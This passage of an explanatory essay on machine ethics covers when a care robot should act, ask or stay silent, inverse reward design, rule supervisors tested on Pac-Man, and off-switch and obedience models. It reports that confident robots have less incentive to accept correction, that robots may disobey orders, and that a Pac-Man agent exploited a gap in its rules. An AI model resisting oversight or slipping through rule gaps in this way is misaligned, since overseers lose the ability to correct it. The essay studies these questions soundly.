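- **asking:** 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

Asking works well because the robot then makes the remark only if the rule allows it. With these stakes, asking is best when the probability that the encoding is faithful is between 0.2 and 0.98. Below 0.2 the robot should keep quiet, and above 0.98 it should speak without asking.

Now suppose the engineers have a test that passes every faithful encoding and 30% of unfaithful ones. The probability that an encoding passes is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, so the probability that one that has passed is faithful is 0.9/0.93, or about 0.968. Acting is now worth about 6.5 and asking about 7.7. The robot should still ask, but it would lose much less by acting than it would have before the test.

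The test is worth more when the robot has no one to ask. On a night shift with no manager, the engineers would let the robot speak if the encoding passes and keep it quiet otherwise. That plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6, compared with 0 for staying silent without a test. With a manager available, the test raises the value only from 7 to 7.14, because its only benefit is avoiding a question in the 7% of cases where the encoding fails.

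A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the probability to about 0.99. Acting would then be worth 8.9 and asking 7.9, so the robot could act without asking. Repeating the first test would not raise the probability if the same unfaithful encodings passed each time.

Abstaining doesn't always score 0. For the smart home during a fire, it would be the worst choice.

### What the test leaves in doubt

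The calculation assumed that the principle was right. Suppose instead that the centre's owners have a credence of 0.9 in it. The test compares the encoding with the principle, so the chance of passing is 0.93 whether the principle is right or wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, a pass leaves their credence at 0.9 (0.9 × 0.93/0.93).

Suppose the remark loses 100 whenever either the principle or the encoding is wrong, and the two doubts are independent. After the test, the probability that both are right is about 0.968 × 0.9, or 0.871, so acting is worth about −4.2. A perfect encoding would raise this only to −1.

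Asking the manager what the rule means would now waste 2 points. Even if she says that it allows the remark, acting is still worth −1, so the robot should keep quiet whatever she answers. A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the robot does. Here the robot needs better evidence about the principle, which an explanation of the rule's intended meaning can't provide.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

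A robot that can ask about its encoding still needs a way to identify which parts may be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes inferring this from the situations the designer had in mind. The robot follows a reward function, a formula that scores what happens and that engineers usually treat as the definition of what the robot should achieve. The paper instead treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted, much as a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" infers that some are not.

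In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her formula works on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered and her formula doesn't penalise. If the robot follows the formula literally, it may drive into the lava.

Let v be the weights that Alice wrote for each type of terrain, w a candidate for the weights she intended, and M the maps she had in mind. The probability of the candidate is

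P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees Alice's formula. The term φ(v) records how much of each terrain the robot crosses on those maps if it follows v, so w·φ(v) is the score that w gives to this behaviour. A larger β represents a more reliable designer. Z(w) is the total of exp(β w·φ(u)) over every set of weights u that Alice could have written. A candidate therefore becomes more probable if Alice's formula leads to good behaviour by its standards, compared with the other formulas she could have chosen.

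Suppose β is 1 and Alice had only two formulas to choose from, one that sends the robot over ten cells of dirt and one that sends it over ten cells of grass. She chose the dirt. If she values a cell of dirt at 0.1 and a cell of grass at −0.2, the routes are worth 1 and −2 to her, and the probability that she chooses dirt is e¹/(e¹ + e⁻²), or about 0.95. If the two values are swapped, it is about 0.05. Her choice is therefore good evidence that she prefers dirt to grass. But neither route contains lava, so these probabilities don't depend on how she values lava, and the robot learns nothing about that from her formula.

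The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose it thinks a cell of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised its average score would cross the lava to save 3 points' worth of time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The shortcut could score 3 − 10 = −7, so the robot goes around. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the formula literally, even when they had no lava detector. They did less well when a classifier had already sorted all terrain into the types that Alice knew about.

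The same reasoning applies to the engineer who wrote "never assert what you believe to be false". She may have been thinking only of conversations in which people either lied or told the whole truth. A rule against lying and a rule against all deception would lead to the same behaviour in those conversations, so the robot should be unsure which one she intended and ask before it makes the remark about the surgery. But if her test conversations included misleading true statements and she failed to notice them, the robot would wrongly take her rule as evidence that she approved of such statements.

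Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Their method assumes that the intended objective is a weighted sum of features, and it can't be expected to work if none of the objectives the robot considers is close to the intended one. It also uses a simple model of designers' errors, whereas real designers may be systematically biased.

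Later work relaxed some of these demands. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot combines them as separate pieces of evidence. A care centre could write one rule for the exercise room and another for the dementia ward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the robot can assign probabilities to the possible objectives and update them, but it still assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true objective. A robot can use methods like these to find out what Alice wanted, but if she wanted something wrong, the robot will pursue it too.

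### Supervisors that check each act

Another approach, like Jilk's governor, checks the robot's acts one at a time as it works. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, applies this approach to a program that had learned to play Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", the player can also eat ghosts for extra points. The researchers added a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts.

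Before each move, a supervisor translates the positions of the player and the ghosts into logical facts, and a theorem prover works out which moves the rules forbid. The program then picks the remaining move it rates highest. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules it satisfies minus the number it breaks, recommends the highest-scoring move and saves a report.

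In 100 games without the supervisor, the program ate an average of 1.7 ghosts per game and won 87% of the time. With the supervisor, it ate none and won 92%. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) report in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* that in 1,000 later games, the supervised program ate about 43 ghosts in total, nearly always because it was trapped between two of them.

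A "vegetarian" version, whose only ban was on eating the blue ghost, revealed a fault in the encoding. The rule covered a ghost only once it had become edible. In one game, the player and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, so the ghost became edible after the supervisor had approved the move. The player ate it without breaking any rule as written. The researchers found this in the game's records and added a rule to keep the player out of such places. The situation never came up in 1,000 games with a better-trained player, even without the new rule. If they had tested only that player, they might never have found the fault.

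Rules can also be too cautious. When the researchers banned the player from whole regions around the power pellets, it lost every game, because it needed the food in those regions to win. It won 13.9% of games when they banned only the power pellets. The program's learned strategy didn't account for the ban, so when its preferred move was forbidden, it sometimes stood still as its second choice until a ghost caught it. The supervisor doesn't plan ahead, so it can approve a series of moves that ends in a trap, just as a governor can let the robot promise two patients the same hour.

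The later paper *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) also uses the supervisor in training, to decide which moves to punish. The rules can state that one thing counts as another. A traffic code might forbid drivers to proceed at a red light but permit them to turn right if it is safe. To apply this, a car needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps another that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The care centre could likewise add a rule that saying something true in order to mislead counts as deceiving. A supervisor could enforce this without any retraining, but it would still need to identify which remarks would mislead a patient. That is harder than reading the exact ghost positions that the Pac-Man supervisor receives.

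De Sanctis and colleagues tested their supervisor program for the rehabilitation robot in 750 randomly generated situations. It chose the required response every time, in an average of 76 milliseconds. The researchers derived the required responses from the program's own rules and simulated the robot's perceptions, so the result is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but no evidence about whether the rules are right or whether the robot would detect a patient's pain.

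### Testing again when the values change

A supervisor with fixed rules may not suit a machine that adapts to its users. If the machine stores what it learns as explicit rules or rankings, the re-checks that Dennis and Fisher suggest could flag any user preferences that seem to conflict with standard ethics.

Suppose a smart home adds up utilities, with +10 for keeping people safe and −1 for waking them at night. Evacuating a sleeping resident during a fire scores +9. If she complains each time the home wakes her, it might learn to score waking her at −12. Evacuating her would then score −2, and the home would let her sleep through a fire. A supervisor that used the learned values would approve this, and one with a fixed rule about fires would object only once the house was burning. Re-running the fire scenario after every change to the values would reveal the problem while there was still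 time to correct it.

Re-testing covers only the scenarios on the list. If the list includes fires but no gas leaks, the home could pass and still let her sleep through a leak. The standard answers can also be wrong for a particular person. Suppose one of the robot's scenarios requires it to tell a patient her test results, and the robot has learned that this patient never wants to hear bad news. The re-test would flag a conflict, but somebody would still have to decide whether the robot has learned something bad or the scenario leaves out a legitimate exception.

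### Asking too often, and asking someone who is wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with nearly the same three options as the care robot. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Its advantage over the better of them is either the expected loss that a veto would prevent or the expected gain that an approval would allow, whichever is smaller.

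For the calming remark, these numbers were 10 and 9 before the test, so asking was worth up to 9 points. After the test they are about 3.2 and 9.7, so the robot should ask only if asking does less than 3.2 points of harm. As the robot becomes more confident, it has less reason to let anyone correct it. A robot that is certain what the person wants will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

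Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty, and that exaggerating its doubt does more harm when the robot has more options to choose from. An underconfident care robot would keep interrupting the staff with the same kind of false alarms that lead self-critical models to revise good answers.

The centre can reduce the number of questions by having the robot ask about rules instead of individual remarks. If the manager decides whether true but misleading statements count as deception, her answer settles every later case of that kind. If asking a question counts as a loss of 2, that loss is 0.04 per remark when spread over fifty remarks. Asking about facts, such as whether a daughter is still coming at three, saves fewer questions because the robot has to ask again each time.

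People also give wrong answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the manager is wrong with probability e, whichever answer is correct. Before the test, asking is worth 7 − 19e, which is better than silence unless she is wrong more than about 37% of the time. After the test, asking is worth about 7.7 − 12.9e, and the robot would do better to act without asking if she is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time.

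If the manager wrongly refuses, the patient misses a comforting remark worth 10, but if she wrongly approves, the remark loses 100. A manager who has answered too many questions may start approving everything, and then asking her leads to the same action, only later. Before the test, asking would then be worth −1 for the action minus 2 for the delay, or −3.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot of the second kind does at least as well as the obedient one, and that it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders, though only by sometimes disobeying.

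The proof assumes the robot's model of the person is correct. In simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. A model with irrelevant extra features did less damage and made the robot more obedient. Suppose a nurse tells the care robot not to offer a patient a drink, and the robot has no term for "contains medicine". It finds no reason for the order, so it may conclude the nurse is mistaken when its own encoding is at fault.

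Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check whether its model of human preferences is adequate. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. A robot with an adequate model can nearly always find some. If the robot often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This is useful because the robot doesn't need to know what is missing. The check would fail if the robot found preferences that fit the nurse's orders but weren't the real reasons for them.

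### Who should answer?

The off-switch game defines the right act as the one that serves the overseer's own preferences, so she can make a mistake only by misjudging what she wants. A manager who wanted the robot to lie to patients to keep them quiet, and who always approved such lies, would count as a perfect overseer. Inverse reward design has the same limitation because it infers the objective the designer intended.

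The managers who wrote "do not deceive patients" are the best people to ask whether they meant to forbid true but misleading statements. But writing the rule doesn't make them authorities on whether it is right. If they confirm that it permits the remark about the surgery, the robot can raise the probability that its encoding is faithful to nearly 1, but it should leave the probability for the principle itself at 0.9.

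The managers' opinions about deception may still be some evidence about whether the principle is right, especially if they have reasons for them. The opinions of nurses, ethicists and patients may be evidence too. If a patient says she would rather not hear bad news, she may also release the staff from a duty they owe her, which the managers can't do on her behalf.

When these people disagree, there may be no settled answer for a machine to learn. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, call this "normative indeterminacy", a lack of prior standards or consensus. They use "normative uncertainty" for unknown features of an environment that a machine has to learn in order to behave optimally, a narrower sense than moral philosophers give the term. They think developers should give everyone affected a way to object, and treat objections as a sign that the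 specification may need to change, rather than resolve such disagreements on other people's behalf.

The group of people consulted about a machine's rules can be narrow. For the rehabilitation robot, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, all computing researchers who had published on rules of this type. The experts improved the rules, and one suggested adding a rule for patients who complain during exercise. They disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data when she hasn't consented. Two thought the rule protected her autonomy, while one thought it was simply a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues agreed with the latter. Patients and nurses might have raised different objections.

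If a nurse tells the robot "that is what the rule says, and it's cruel", she has confirmed that the rule was encoded correctly but challenged the principle. The robot should record both parts of her answer and send her objection to people who can change the rule. In the meantime, the centre can decide who may stop or authorise an action based on which mistake would be worse. If a remark might mislead a patient, the centre could let anyone on the ward stop the robot from making it, but let only a few people authorise it. For a fire alarm, anyone should be able to start an evacuation, but only a few people should be able to cancel it.
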